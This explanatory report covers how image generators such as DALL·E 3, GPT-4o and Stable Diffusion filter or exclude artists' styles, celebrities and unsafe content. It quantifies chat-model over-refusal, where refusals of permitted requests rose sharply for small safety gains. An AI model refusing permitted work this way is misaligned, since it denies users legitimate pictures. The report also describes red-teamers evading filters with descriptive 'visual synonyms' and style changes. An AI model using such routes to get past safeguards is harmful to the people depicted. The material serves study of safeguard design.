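DALL·E 3 accepted only text, but GPT-4o's image generator, released in March 2025, also accepted pictures. An uploaded picture can supply a likeness that the model never learned, so OpenAI needed to check uploads too. One of its checks sorted uploads into realistic pictures of adults, realistic pictures of children, and everything else. At launch, users could not edit realistic pictures of children.

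On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, this classifier identified 97% of the realistic images of children, but one in five of the pictures it labelled as children showed something else. It correctly labelled only 77.6% of the realistic images of adults. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, which is defensible for child safety but would have stopped some young-looking adults from editing their own photographs. The classifier can't help enforce OpenAI's rule that users must have the consent of any real person whose picture they edit, because consent isn't visible in a photograph.

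The last filter examines the finished image. OpenAI added a classifier to DALL·E 3 to detect and remove pictures of public figures, but did not explain how the classifier recognised them. It described its classifier for sexual images in much more detail, and that description helps show why filtering finished images is difficult.

That classifier combined CLIP's unchanged image encoder with a small model that turned the encoding into a score. OpenAI first labelled the training images by running a text filter on their prompts, but prompts the filter flagged often produced acceptable images, and the wrong labels made the classifier worse. OpenAI then inspected 1,024 of the images by hand to choose a cutoff for a Microsoft image-checking service, and used that service to relabel the images.

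The classifier also tended to pass a picture if most of it was harmless. OpenAI therefore pasted sexual images onto harmless ones, covering a fifth of the area, and trained the classifier on the result. OpenAI also pasted harmless images onto harmless ones, so that the classifier wouldn't just learn to detect pasting. On 64 difficult images, many of them with only a small offensive area, the first version caught one and the final version caught 50. It caught nine of those because it examined three parts of each picture instead of only the centre. On a separate test set, the share of harmless images that the classifier flagged fell from 22.3% to 10.4%.

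A similar check for faces would have to recognize a celebrity in the background of a crowd. Styles are probably even harder to detect, because a style has no outline to look for. Even Somepalli and colleagues' purpose-built style model often matched a work to the wrong artist, and a filter with that error rate would block many innocent pictures.

A service can also regenerate a flagged image instead of withholding it. When DALL·E 3's classifier detected a sexual image, the system ran the prompt again and used the same classifier to steer denoising away from whatever had triggered it. OpenAI describes this method only for sexual content.

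### How the filters changed

By September 2026, OpenAI was using models that reason about a written policy for much of what it had earlier done with lists and simple classifiers.

| Generator | Check on the request | Check on uploaded pictures | Check on the finished picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DALL·E 3 (October 2023) | Chat refusal, blocklists, prompt classifier, rewriting | None needed: text only | Image classifiers |
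| GPT-4o (March 2025) | Chat refusal, text classifiers | Image classifiers | Classifiers and a reasoning model |
| Images 2.0 (April 2026) | Safety classifiers, then a reasoning model | Reasoning model | Reasoning model |
| Images 2.5 (September 2026) | Language-model policy checks, then a reasoning model | Reasoning model, with picture and request judged together | Reasoning model |

OpenAI says the reasoning model for Images 2.5 is trained to reason about the intent behind a prompt and about OpenAI's content policies. The model checks everything that goes into the image generator and then the picture that comes out, and it can stop the process at either point. Checking an uploaded photograph together with the prompt matters because the two can be harmless separately but produce a harmful edit when combined. For example, a holiday snapshot and a request for a prison uniform could produce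 a damaging fake of the person in the snapshot.

Since 2025, OpenAI's descriptions of its filters have not mentioned blocklists or removing names from prompts. OpenAI presumably still keeps some list of names, since public figures could opt out of being depicted.

### Testing DALL·E 3 on public figures

OpenAI's first published measurements show how one old system handled famous faces under a ban on public figures that OpenAI has since dropped.

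During a trial with early users, OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests and found public figures in about 3,500 images, or just under 2.6%. It then added refusals by ChatGPT, a longer blocklist and the check on finished images, and tested these changes in two ways.

For the first test, GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts that asked for public figures. OpenAI ran them through the whole system and used a classifier to find images with faces. GPT-4 then identified the faces, and people reviewed the identifications. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images from the early version and in none from the launch version.

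The 2.5% is surprisingly low for prompts that asked for public figures outright, especially since OpenAI also reports that the early model could reliably draw them. This is probably because the early version already had some filters, including rewriting. The zero is also uncertain. If each prompt produced one image, a true failure rate of up to about 0.6% would be consistent with no failures in 500 attempts. GPT-4 identified the faces, so the count may also have missed people it didn't recognise.

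For the second, harder test, OpenAI chose 500 prompts from the trial that had been likely to produce public figures, although many didn't ask for one as plainly as the synthetic prompts did. About 0.7% produced a picture of a public figure. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, and the image component, which included the check on finished pictures, refused another 29.0%. The remaining 36.5% or so produced pictures without public figures.

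The filters stopped nearly all images of public figures by refusing almost two-thirds of the requests. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the refused users wanted a public figure. Real users' prompts were often indirect, so some of those refused had probably asked for something the rules allowed.

### What extra caution costs

Over-refusal means refusing a request that the service's own rules allow. OpenAI measured both over-refusal and unsafe results for GPT-4o's image generator, so readers can see the trade-off between them.

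OpenAI hired outside red-teamers, people who try to defeat a system's safeguards to find its weaknesses. It turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test and ran it twice, once with only the filters that check prompts and finished images, and once with the chat model also able to refuse. OpenAI repeated the comparison with thousands of machine-written conversations and with prompts modelled on real use.

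| Test prompts | Unsafe results: filters only | Unsafe results: with chat refusals | Over-refusal: filters only | Over-refusal: with chat refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From human red-teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Machine-written | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Modelled on real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the red-teamers' prompts, chat refusals prevented about a third of the unsafe results but more than doubled the rate of wrongful refusals. If OpenAI calculated both rates over the same conversations, chat refusals prevented 16 unsafe results per 1,000 conversations and added 85 wrongful refusals, or about five for each unsafe result prevented. On the machine-written prompts, the same calculation gives more than eleven wrongful refusals for each unsafe result prevented.

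A chat model has to decide whether to refuse a request before the image exists. A request for a bloody battlefield might produce an acceptable history painting or something gruesome, and the chat model can only predict which. A check on the finished image examines the actual result, but by then the service has spent compute on an image it may discard.

How much over-refusal is acceptable also depends on the subject. In the 364 red-team conversations about erotic content, chat refusals cut unsafe results from 2.9% to 2.1% but raised over-refusal from 8.8% to 11.6%. Many people would accept a few more refusals to prevent a sexual fake of a real person. The same rate of refusal is harder to justify for a caricature of a minister, where refusing a legitimate picture may do more harm than allowing a bad one.

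For the prompts modelled on real use, chat refusals changed very little in either direction. The unsafe rate was about 7%, higher than in the adversarial tests, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. It chose these prompts from across its safety categories, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users' pictures broke the rules.

At more than 3 billion images a week, even one wrongful refusal per thousand requests would affect about 3 million requests a week.

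### Words and pictures together

The clearest evidence for checking the generated image as well as the prompt comes from OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images in all its safety categories and generated 3,112 images from them. An automated grader judged each image ten times and found, by consensus, that 685 broke the rules. OpenAI then worked out which of the 685 each filter would have stopped.

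| Result for the 685 violating images | Images | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt check would stop it | 529 | 77.2% |
| Image check would stop it | 598 | 87.3% |
| At least one of the two would stop it | 658 | 96.1% |
| Neither would stop it | 27 | 3.9% |

A service that checked only prompts would have let 156 of these images through. Adding the image check reduces that to 27. The prompt check also stopped 60 images that the image check would have missed, presumably because some images look harmless without the prompt.

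Using two filters together helps most when they fail on different cases. If these two had failed independently, about 20 images would have got past both. In fact 27 did, only a little more, so the filters shared some weaknesses, but not many.

Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before it draws. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a forbidden request into a safe one, for the same purpose as DALL·E 3's rewriting. Before filtering, 464 of 6,944 images (6.7%) broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. But the filters would have stopped only 87.5% of those 464, and the prompt check did especially badly, at 47.8%. This is probably because the requests that the thinking model failed to recognise as harmful were also difficult for a filter. With the filters applied, the result was safe for 99.1% of images in the ordinary mode and 99.2%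 in thinking mode.

Both percentages count a blocked violation as safe and ignore over-refusal, so a service that refused everything would score 100%. The percentages also depend on the grader. If the grader and the safety model both fail to flag the same kind of violating picture, those pictures count as safe.

### Images 2.5

For its September 2026 release, OpenAI compared two new models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 on a fixed set of adversarial prompts. The user saw a forbidden image for 1.09% of the prompts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with Images 2.0.

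These differences may be due to chance. OpenAI compared the models prompt by prompt and found no statistically significant difference in the share of forbidden images shown, either overall or in any policy area. But Sunburst responded to significantly more of the prompts with a safe picture (77.0% against 75.2%), so its filters had less to block.

The same Images 2.0 model had let through about 0.9% in OpenAI's April test, compared with 1.64% in September. The two tests used different adversarial prompts and scoring methods, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the filters got worse. For the same reason, a failure rate measured on one set of prompts can't be applied to another test or to ordinary use.

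The published results cover all of OpenAI's policy areas together, from violence and self-harm to political content, so they include little about named people. Fabricated or compromising depictions of real people fall under "Other", along with religious figures, religious satire and attempts to trick the model. Sunburst showed a forbidden image for 1.64% of the prompts in that group. OpenAI publishes no separate score for artists' styles, so no one outside the company knows how often a request for a living illustrator's style succeeds. OpenAI also stopped reporting over-refusal in its documents for Images 2.0 and 2.5.

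### Descriptions and faces that nobody requested

A prompt can get past a block by describing a person instead of naming them. OpenAI uses the term "visual synonyms" for harmless words that lead to a forbidden picture. Its red-teamers got recognisable public figures from DALL·E 3 with words that only suggested who was meant. Blocklists don't stop such prompts. A chat or reasoning model does better because it can often identify whom a description fits, but it will also flag some descriptions that fit nobody in particular.

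The red-teamers also found that asking for a different visual style could get a request past a refusal, or make an unconvincing fake believable. Some safeguards differed between ChatGPT and the developer interface, so the result could depend on which one a person used.

A service can produce a real person's likeness even when the user isn't trying to evade its checks. Early DALL·E 3 occasionally generated a real celebrity's face when the prompt described only a kind of celebrity and named no one. Training can explain this. If many of the pictures captioned with a type of celebrity show the same few people, an average example of that type will look like one of them. Checking the prompt can't reliably prevent this, because the prompt contains nothing wrong and the problem appears only in the finished image. This is partly why OpenAI added its check for public figures in finished images.

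### Signatures that nobody asked for

In October 2026, Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab, a journalism publication, reported that ChatGPT was adding real cartoonists' signatures to cartoons in the style of *The New Yorker*. One such cartoon had already gone viral. After the singer Dolly Parton and the actor Tim Curry both died in August, a fan asked ChatGPT for "a New Yorker-style cartoon" and posted the result, which showed them entering heaven arm in arm. It was signed "BLOPER", the signature of the *New Yorker* cartoonist Brendan Loper, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names* (2026). Loper, who had nothing to do with the cartoon, first heard of it from his twin brother, and strangers then wrote to ask whether it was his.

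Deck's report, quoted at length in The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026), documented more than 15 cartoonists whose signatures had appeared on such images. Some of the examples came from online forums. In Deck's own tests, ChatGPT produced the signatures of George Booth, Liza Donnelly, Ellis Rosen and Saul Steinberg, who won the 1987 case over the film poster.

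OpenAI declined to explain how its models had learned the signatures. Condé Nast, which owns *The New Yorker*, has had a licensing deal with OpenAI since 2024, but a spokesperson for the magazine said it had never allowed a developer to train on its cartoons. The models probably learned the signatures the same way early versions of Stable Diffusion learned to reproduce Getty's watermark. If cartoons of a certain kind nearly always have a signature in the corner, a model learns that the signature is part of how they look.

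A filter for living artists' names doesn't catch this, because the fan named a magazine, and OpenAI's exception for studio styles could plausibly cover a magazine too. After Nieman Lab contacted OpenAI, ChatGPT began to show a warning on requests for *New Yorker*-style cartoons. Blocking the magazine's name addressed the reported wording, but TechSpot notes that ChatGPT was still putting real cartoonists' names on some generic cartoons when the report came out.

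A service can better catch a signature by checking the finished picture. Signatures are small and have a fairly stable shape, so the service could look for writing near the edges and compare it with known signatures, or remove any signature the user hadn't requested. It would have to train the check on small details, as OpenAI did for sexual images.

Removing the signature would prevent the worst confusion about who drew a cartoon. Loper calls his signature "the certificate of authenticity", and forging it does him a separate harm from copying his style. But removing it would leave the style unchanged and take away the most obvious clue to whose style it is.

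OpenAI's Images 2.5 does label its pictures in other ways, with metadata about their origin and an invisible watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID. These labels can help someone who suspects a picture and knows how to check it, but they do much less for the thousands of people who see a funny cartoon on Facebook and share it.

### Who gets on the list

Any system that depends on names has to be updated as new illustrators become popular, people opt out and, if the rule covers only living artists, artists die. In 2023 OpenAI promised to update its list of living artists "as required", but didn't say what would prompt an update. A reasoning model can apply a general rule to a person who isn't on any list, but only if it recognises them. The image model may be able to imitate a young illustrator whose following is too small for the filter to recognise them.

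Filters can cover fictional characters unevenly. Diemer (2026), in *«Globi und die dreisten Diebe»*, reports that AI companies are afraid to copy Mickey Mouse but leave the heroes of German-language children's books unprotected. ChatGPT copies Globi, a well-known Swiss character, and publishers are going to court to change this. Companies may simply be filtering according to legal risk, which would protect the owners best able to sue.

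Axel Scheffler, who illustrated *The Gruffalo*, said in November 2026 that he was "seriously considering" legal action against AI companies after seeing AI-generated pictures of the monster in Silicon Valley and at Oktoberfest. His complaint led TechRadar to try his characters on ChatGPT and Gemini for its article *The Gruffalo's illustrator is 'seriously considering' suing AI companies*. TechRadar argues that the complaint is less about the usual dispute over training than about what happens when a generator produces a recognisable copyrighted character.

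In some ways, a character is easier for a filter to detect than a style. The Gruffalo has the same tusks, claws and purple prickles in every picture, so a service can compare a finished image with reference drawings. The publisher could supply those drawings when it asks for protection, much as a public figure could supply photographs when opting out. The filter wouldn't need to be trained on the character beforehand, and it would work whatever the user typed. Scheffler's way of drawing trees and mice would still be much harder to detect.

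### When the user runs the model

All the measures described so far depend on the developer controlling the system. A hosted service can quickly add an image check, correct a list, or suspend an account that repeatedly tries to get around the blocks. None of this helps once the weights are public, because users can delete the filters, as they did with the first version of Stable Diffusion. Any lasting protection then has to come from the training data or the weights.

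## Leaving artists and celebrities out of the training data

A developer who leaves an artist's works or a celebrity's photographs out of the training data doesn't need a filter for that name, so a user who downloads the weights has no filter to switch off. But those pictures are hard to find among hundreds of millions or billions before training starts.

### Finding the pictures

The easiest way to exclude an artist or celebrity is to search the captions for the name and drop every matching image. Web captions are so unreliable that about four in ten of the dropped images wouldn't show the person or style. Losing these images wastes data but doesn't weaken the protection.

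The pictures that the search misses are a bigger problem. Verma and colleagues counted only 172 pictures of the actor Thandiwe Newton, yet the model imitated her face far better than the faces of celebrities with similar counts. She is also known as Thandie Newton, and that spelling accounted for another 12,177 pictures. The painter Gustav Adolf Mossa had 19 pictures under his full name and 15,850 under "Mossa". A developer who searched only for "Thandiwe Newton" and "Gustav Adolf Mossa" would have left nearly all of these pictures in the training data.

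Many captions don't name the person in the picture. Verma and colleagues ran face recognition on 100,000 random LAION pictures, looking for ten very well-known people. They found 120 matches, and only six of those pictures had the person's name in the caption. They consider this gap small, because no one person's uncaptioned pictures made up more than 0.051% of the sample. But it is large for someone trying to exclude these people, since a caption search would have missed 114 of the 120 pictures. Some of the matches may be wrong, because 52 were of Abraham Lincoln, which would mean the whole collection has more than a million pictures of him.

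Pictures of a person do less to teach the model that person's name if the captions leave it out. The model can still learn the face from them, and a user might then get it by describing the person.

An image classifier can find pictures regardless of their captions. For faces, Verma and colleagues collected up to ten reference photographs of each person and used a recognition network to measure how similar other faces were to them. In their tests, photographs of the same person scored at least 0.56 on average and photographs of different people at most 0.36, so a cutoff of 0.46 separated the two groups. Artists' styles overlapped more. The classifier couldn't distinguish the Japanese printmakers Kitagawa Utamaro and Tsukioka Yoshitoshi, so using it to exclude one would also remove much of the other's work.

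Running classifiers on billions of pictures also takes a lot of compute. Verma and colleagues avoided this by applying theirs only to pictures that a caption search had found. That was good enough for counting, but a developer who did the same would miss any picture whose caption didn't name the artist or celebrity.

### How many pictures are enough

Exclusion doesn't have to be perfect if a model needs many pictures of someone before it can imitate them. The direct way to find out how many is to train a model from scratch repeatedly, each time with a different number of pictures of the same artist. Verma and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $10 million for one artist with 100,000 pictures.

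They compared different names within existing models instead. They chose 400 names for each of four sets (celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists) and estimated how many pictures of each the training data contained. They then used three versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 1,000 images per name, 200 from each of five prompts such as "A painting in the style of X".

A face or style network scored how closely the generated images resembled the most similar training pictures. Verma and colleagues sorted the names from rarest to most common and used a statistical algorithm to find the first point where the scores jumped, which they call the imitation threshold.

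| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

The paper summarises these results as a threshold of 200 to 600 pictures, and concludes that models can't imitate anything that appears fewer than 200 times in the training data. That conclusion doesn't fit the paper's own figures for art, where three of the four distinct thresholds are below 200. A developer who wanted to be safe would aim for fewer than 100 pictures.

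Politicians have lower thresholds than celebrities, probably because about twice as many of their pictures show them alone. Verma and colleagues attribute version 2.1's higher thresholds to its different text encoder. Mostaque blamed the same change when Greg Rutkowski's name stopped working.

Human judgments mostly matched the thresholds. Fifteen people rated images of 40 celebrities, half of whom were above the threshold, and their ratings matched the threshold's prediction 82.5% of the time. One art expert rated images in the styles of 20 artists, and those ratings matched the threshold's prediction 95% of the time.

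The method depends on three assumptions:

- all the names in a set are equally easy to learn from the same number of pictures;
- nothing else affects both the number of pictures and the quality of the imitation;
- every picture of a person or style teaches the model equally well.

Verma and colleagues tested the first assumption by comparing names with nearly equal counts and found average differences in score close to zero. This is weak support because some of the averages are negative, so positive and negative differences between pairs could have cancelled out. The second is doubtful because famous people probably have sharper photographs and more accurate captions as well as more pictures. The third fails in some of their own examples. The training data contained 706 pictures of Cacee Cobb, well above the threshold, but only six showed her alone, and the model imitated her poorly.

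Exclusion is much easier for people with few pictures in the training data than for the most famous. Verma and colleagues put the number of Van Gogh's pictures in the data at 213,000. To leave fewer than the threshold of 200, a developer would have to remove more than 99.9% of them. A filter that caught 99% would still leave 2,130. For an illustrator with 1,000 pictures, a filter would need to catch just over 80%.

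This calculation is only a rough guide. The threshold describes a whole set of artists, so a model might learn a particularly distinctive style from fewer pictures. The count of 213,000 also covers only pictures whose captions name Van Gogh, all of which a simple search for his name would find. It leaves out pictures that are harder to catch, such as a poster captioned only "Starry Night". Verma and colleagues don't claim that the thresholds hold for other models or datasets.

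### Asking artists to opt out

Artists can identify their own work better than a classifier can, so a developer can let them choose which of their pictures to leave out. The startup Spawning built a search engine, Have I Been Trained, that let people search image models' training data for their pictures and ask to have them removed. In December 2022, Spawning announced that Stability AI would take these requests into account when training Stable Diffusion 3, according to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*.

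By the March 2023 deadline, the opt-outs covered about 80 million pictures, or 1.4% of the 5.85 billion in LAION-5B. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that just over 40,000 of these, about one in 2,000, were opted out individually. The rest came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rightsholders such as Shutterstock, so an artist's protection depended largely on whether their platform had made an arrangement with Spawning.

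Spawning's registry grew to about 2 billion reservations by October 2024, according to Spawning's *Responsible Dataset Creation and Governance*. Developers could check a list of image addresses against it with *datadiligence*, a small software package. They needed to check again before each training run, because artists might have opted out since the dataset was compiled. Checking addresses can also miss copies of a picture on other websites, because each copy has a different address.

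The registry is no longer current. *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (Keller, 2026) reports that it was discontinued after Spawning apparently ceased operating in the summer of 2025. A catalogue entry, *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, lists an update in September 2025 but describes the public site as under maintenance. Even when the registry was running, it had an effect only if developers chose to use it.

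The main opt-out method today is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers, the programs that visit sites automatically, which pages they may collect. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promise that their crawlers will obey it. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news media standards body IPTC, counts at least ten independent mechanisms for publishers, which sometimes conflict. IPTC's March 2026 guidance recommended thirteen techniques.

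An attempt to agree on common terms has made little progress. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, set up a working group on AI preferences in January 2025. Publishers wanted to stop AI systems from summarising their pages as well as training on them, while AI developers objected to broader restrictions. After two contentious meetings, the group's chairs cut the draft to two categories, one for training foundation models and one for something like traditional search. According to Keller, the group hadn't agreed on either category. The network company Cloudflare introduced its own signals, which let a site allow search but refuse AI training.

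None of these signals helps much when a fan reposts an illustration on a site that permits training. The illustrator doesn't control that site, and the copy may have lost any opt-out stored in the original file.

A study for the European Commission proposes a registry that identifies pictures by their content. An artist would register an opt-out along with a fingerprint, which is a code that a program computes from the picture. The developer would compute the same kind of code for every picture in the training data and look for matches. According to Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, matching still works after compression, cropping and minor edits, and artists could change their minds later by updating the registry.

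Preiss (2026) reported in July that an EU study had found a copyright registry for AI training opt-outs feasible and recommended a pilot (*EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*). Britain had also considered a "do not train" registry, but its government shelved the wider plan after creators objected to the burden of opting out, according to Out-Law News' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*.

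Fingerprints would solve the problem of copies, but a fan's new painting in the artist's style has a different fingerprint, and a model can still learn the style from it. The system suits celebrities even less. Photographers usually own the copyright in pictures of famous people, so an actor would need many photographers to opt out.

### Starting from licensed pictures

A developer can avoid most of this searching by collecting only pictures it has permission to use. Adobe markets its Firefly models as trained this way. According to its help page for contributors, Adobe trained the first commercial version on its stock library, openly licensed pictures and public-domain works. It also pays contributors to the library.

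Adobe's later training summaries give more detail. Adobe says it used no web crawler for Firefly Image Model 5, but searched selected sites, including Flickr, between March 2023 and May 2024 for limited amounts of material in the public domain or under a licence that waives copyright. Adobe trained Firefly Video Model 2, which it released in the EU in August 2026, on more than a billion images. It lists purchased collections and pictures under permissive Creative Commons licences among the sources. AIAL's *Adobe Firefly*, an outside evaluation, rates Adobe's disclosure for an image model as generally high quality, apart from one missing field.

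A licensed collection can still contain styles that the artists never licensed. About 5% of the images used to train Firefly were AI-generated, some with Midjourney, according to Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images*. Sellers had uploaded them to Adobe's stock library, where they passed moderation. If someone used Midjourney to imitate an illustrator and sold the result as stock, Firefly could learn from the imitation without training on the illustrator's own pictures. Adobe's current ban on artists' names in sellers' prompts should reduce this, but Adobe can't easily check which prompt produced a picture.

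Pictures made in Firefly also no longer always come from Adobe's own models. In November 2026, Adobe (2026) presented Firefly as a creative studio that combines its own tools with "top industry AI models". Creative Bloq's *Adobe claims its AI tools are 'commercially safe'* points out that partners such as Google and Runway haven't made the same commitments about training data. Users who care about training data have to check which model the app is using.

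Researchers have also built open collections, such as the Creative Commons pictures used for CommonCanvas, which can still draw Mickey Mouse. Spawning was stricter with Public Domain 12M, choosing 12.4 million pictures from nearly 40 million that were in the public domain or had a copyright waiver. It checked the pictures against its registry and found no matches. Spawning also hosted the pictures itself so that it could replace one after a complaint, whereas LAION supplies only links.

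A model can still learn famous faces from public-domain pictures. For example, official photographs by US federal employees are in the public domain, and many show presidents. A developer who wants to exclude politicians would have to filter for faces even in a collection with no copyright problems.

### A model trained only on photographs

Removing one artist is difficult partly because many other pictures resemble the artist's work. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) tried to leave all art out of the training data. They trained an image model on photographs and tested whether it could learn a painter's style from a few examples.

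The researchers started with a large collection of photographs that already had machine-written captions. They first dropped pictures whose captions contained words such as "painting", "sketch" or "cubism", which removed 4.7%. They then used CLIP to score how well each picture matched a list of art terms and dropped those with high scores, which removed another 16.7%. This left 9.11 million photographs.

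One of the researchers checked 10,000 pictures by hand. Artworks made up 3.15% of a sample before filtering and 0.71% afterwards. Most of those left were sculptures, logos and installations, and the filtered sample contained no paintings. Still, 0.71% of the whole collection is about 65,000 pictures. The collection was also unusually easy to clean because it consisted of photographs to begin with. Ren and colleagues estimate that artworks appear in 32.9% of the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4.

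The researchers also kept art out of the rest of the system. They trained the networks that compress and expand pictures from scratch, and replaced CLIP's text encoder with BERT, a language model trained only on text. BERT may have learned that Van Gogh painted sunflowers, but it was never trained on pictures of them.

Training took 11,432 GPU-hours. The table compares the resulting model with two models trained on more data, using everyday photographs from the COCO collection as the test. FID measures the distance between generated images and real photographs, so lower is better.

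| Model | Training pictures | GPU-hours | FID | CLIP score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs only | 9.11 million | 11,432 | 23.60 | 0.23 |
| CommonCanvas | 30 million | 73,800 | 8.23 | 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 600 million | 150,000 | 12.54 | 0.27 |

The photographs-only model did clearly worse on this test, although it had the best FID on photographs from its own collection. Part of the gap probably comes from its smaller, less varied training set rather than from the absence of art. CommonCanvas had the best FID of the three despite being trained on a twentieth as many pictures as Stable Diffusion, so a model trained on a restricted collection doesn't have to produce poor photographs.

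To add a style, Ren and colleagues trained an adapter on 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists, about 22 on average. The training reduced this error:

$$L=\lVert \epsilon_{\theta\cup\theta'}(z_t,c^{*},t)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2+w\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta\cup\theta'}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\theta$ is the original model's weights, which stay fixed, and $\theta'$ is the adapter's. The caption $c$ describes what a painting shows, and $c^{*}$ is the same caption followed by "in the style of" and a made-up label. The left-hand term trains the model to predict the noise in the painting when the caption includes the label. The right-hand term penalises the adapter for changing the model's predictions when the label is missing, so that the style doesn't appear in ordinary pictures. The number $w$, set to 50, balances the two terms. When Ren and colleagues left out the penalty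 in a test of restyling existing pictures, similarity to the artist's style fell from 0.29 to 0.14.

In a study with 42 participants, 76.2% preferred the adapter's pictures for style to those from Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. This comparison favours the adapter, which had just been trained on carefully selected paintings by the artist. Participants chose the adapter's pictures only 31.5% of the time when the alternative was Stable Diffusion 1.4 with StyleAligned, a method that copies the style of a reference picture during generation.

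Training the same kind of adapter on both models is a fairer test of whether earlier exposure to art matters. Ren and colleagues report that the results were about equally popular. Prior training on art therefore seems to help some methods greatly, but an adapter can work without it.

They also traced which training pictures most influenced some of the results. For an image in the style of Picasso, the top five were all paintings from the adapter's small set, but for images in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top matches were ordinary photographs. The tracing method is approximate, but the result is plausible because photographs also contain strong colours, smooth shapes and sharp outlines. In *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data*, Abrahamsen and Yao (2023) had already produced new painterly styles from their own photographs and a simulated brush, without any artworks.

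Ren and colleagues trained an adapter on 11 works by the painter Alan Kenny, with his permission, and showed him the results. He thought the composition was weak, but he recognised his way of shading landscapes and shapes and expected that people who knew his work would recognise it too. He called the experience "terrifying and a bit exciting at the same time".

The experiment supports a system based on consent. A developer could train a general model without art and offer separate adapters for artists who agree, perhaps for a fee. If an artist later withdrew, the developer could delete that artist's adapter, a small file, without changing the main model.

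Getting artists' consent may be the hard part. Tess, a company that paid artists royalties on AI-generated pictures, contacted 325 illustrators over about six weeks. Its *Learnings from Paying Artists Royalties for AI-Generated Art* reports that 6.5% agreed to have models trained on their work, 22.4% refused and about half never replied. By 2025 Tess had signed up about 37 artists. That might be enough for a magazine that wants a few distinctive styles, but people type far more artists' and celebrities' names into image generators.

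The same experiment shows why exclusion alone doesn't protect a style. Verma and colleagues' thresholds apply to general training on a huge mixture of pictures, but an adapter trained on a single artist needs far fewer pictures of that artist's work, as few as nine in this case. Most professional illustrators have more than nine pictures online, and someone can train an adapter on them without the illustrator's consent. A developer that excludes an artist's work can stop its own model from imitating the artist when a user types their name, but it can't stop someone else from adding the style later.

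### What exclusion costs

Exclusion is cheapest before training starts. If a request arrives later, the developer has to train again or wait for the next model. A new run of 150,000 GPU-hours would occupy 1,000 graphics processors for just over six days, and Verma and colleagues cite a cost of about $600,000 for training Stable Diffusion. No developer would spend that to exclude a single illustrator, so in practice requests wait until enough accumulate or a new version is due anyway. People can keep using the earlier model if its weights are public.

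Stable Diffusion 2.0 shows how little a developer may get for this money. Filtering the data and training again only about halved the number of images flagged in the nudity test. The filter's effect may have been even smaller, because the new text encoder could also have reduced the count by responding less to certain words.

Users complained that the new version's pictures were worse, and some blamed the removal of explicit images and other subjects. Gandikota and colleagues note that such claims are hard to test because training is expensive. A developer would need to train two models, identical except that one's training data included the filtered pictures, and hardly anyone can afford to do that with full-size models.

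Broad filters are likely to do more damage than narrow ones. Removing one illustrator's 1,000 pictures from a collection of 600 million should have no visible effect on the model's other images. A filter that removed every picture that looks like art would take out about a third of Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data, including work nobody objected to, such as paintings by artists who died centuries ago. But the narrow filter depends on finding the right 1,000 pictures, and the developer may not discover its mistakes until someone tries the illustrator's name on the finished model. By then the developer has already paid for the training, so changing the existing weights is more attractive than retraining.

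## Removing a name by fine-tuning the model

A developer can steer a trained model away from a name during image generation without changing the model's weights. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains much the same steering into the weights.

### Steering during generation

Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between the network's prediction with the prompt and its prediction without one. A negative prompt describes what the picture should not contain. The sampling program uses the prediction for the negative prompt, $s$, in place of the prediction without a prompt:

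$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,s,t)+\alpha\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,s,t)\bigr]$$

Each step then moves the picture towards the prompt $c$ and away from $s$. The network still makes two predictions per step, so this takes no extra computation. A service could use an artist's name as the negative prompt for every request.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) points out that when a developer uses negative prompts, they have little control over how much the picture changes, so it always differs significantly from the one the user would otherwise have got. Users also can't use negative prompts themselves.

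Their method, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), has the network make three predictions at each step: with the prompt, with the unwanted concept, and with neither. It then subtracts a correction, $\gamma$, inside the guidance bracket:

$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\alpha\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\gamma\bigr],\qquad \gamma=\mu\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,s,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\bigr]$$

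The multiplier $\mu$ takes a separate value for each number in the latent. The program subtracts the concept's prediction from the prompt's, and if the result reaches a threshold, $\mu$ is zero and that number gets no correction. Otherwise $\mu$ grows with the size of the difference, up to 1. (The paper's printed formula makes 1 the minimum, but its explanation only makes sense if 1 is the maximum.)

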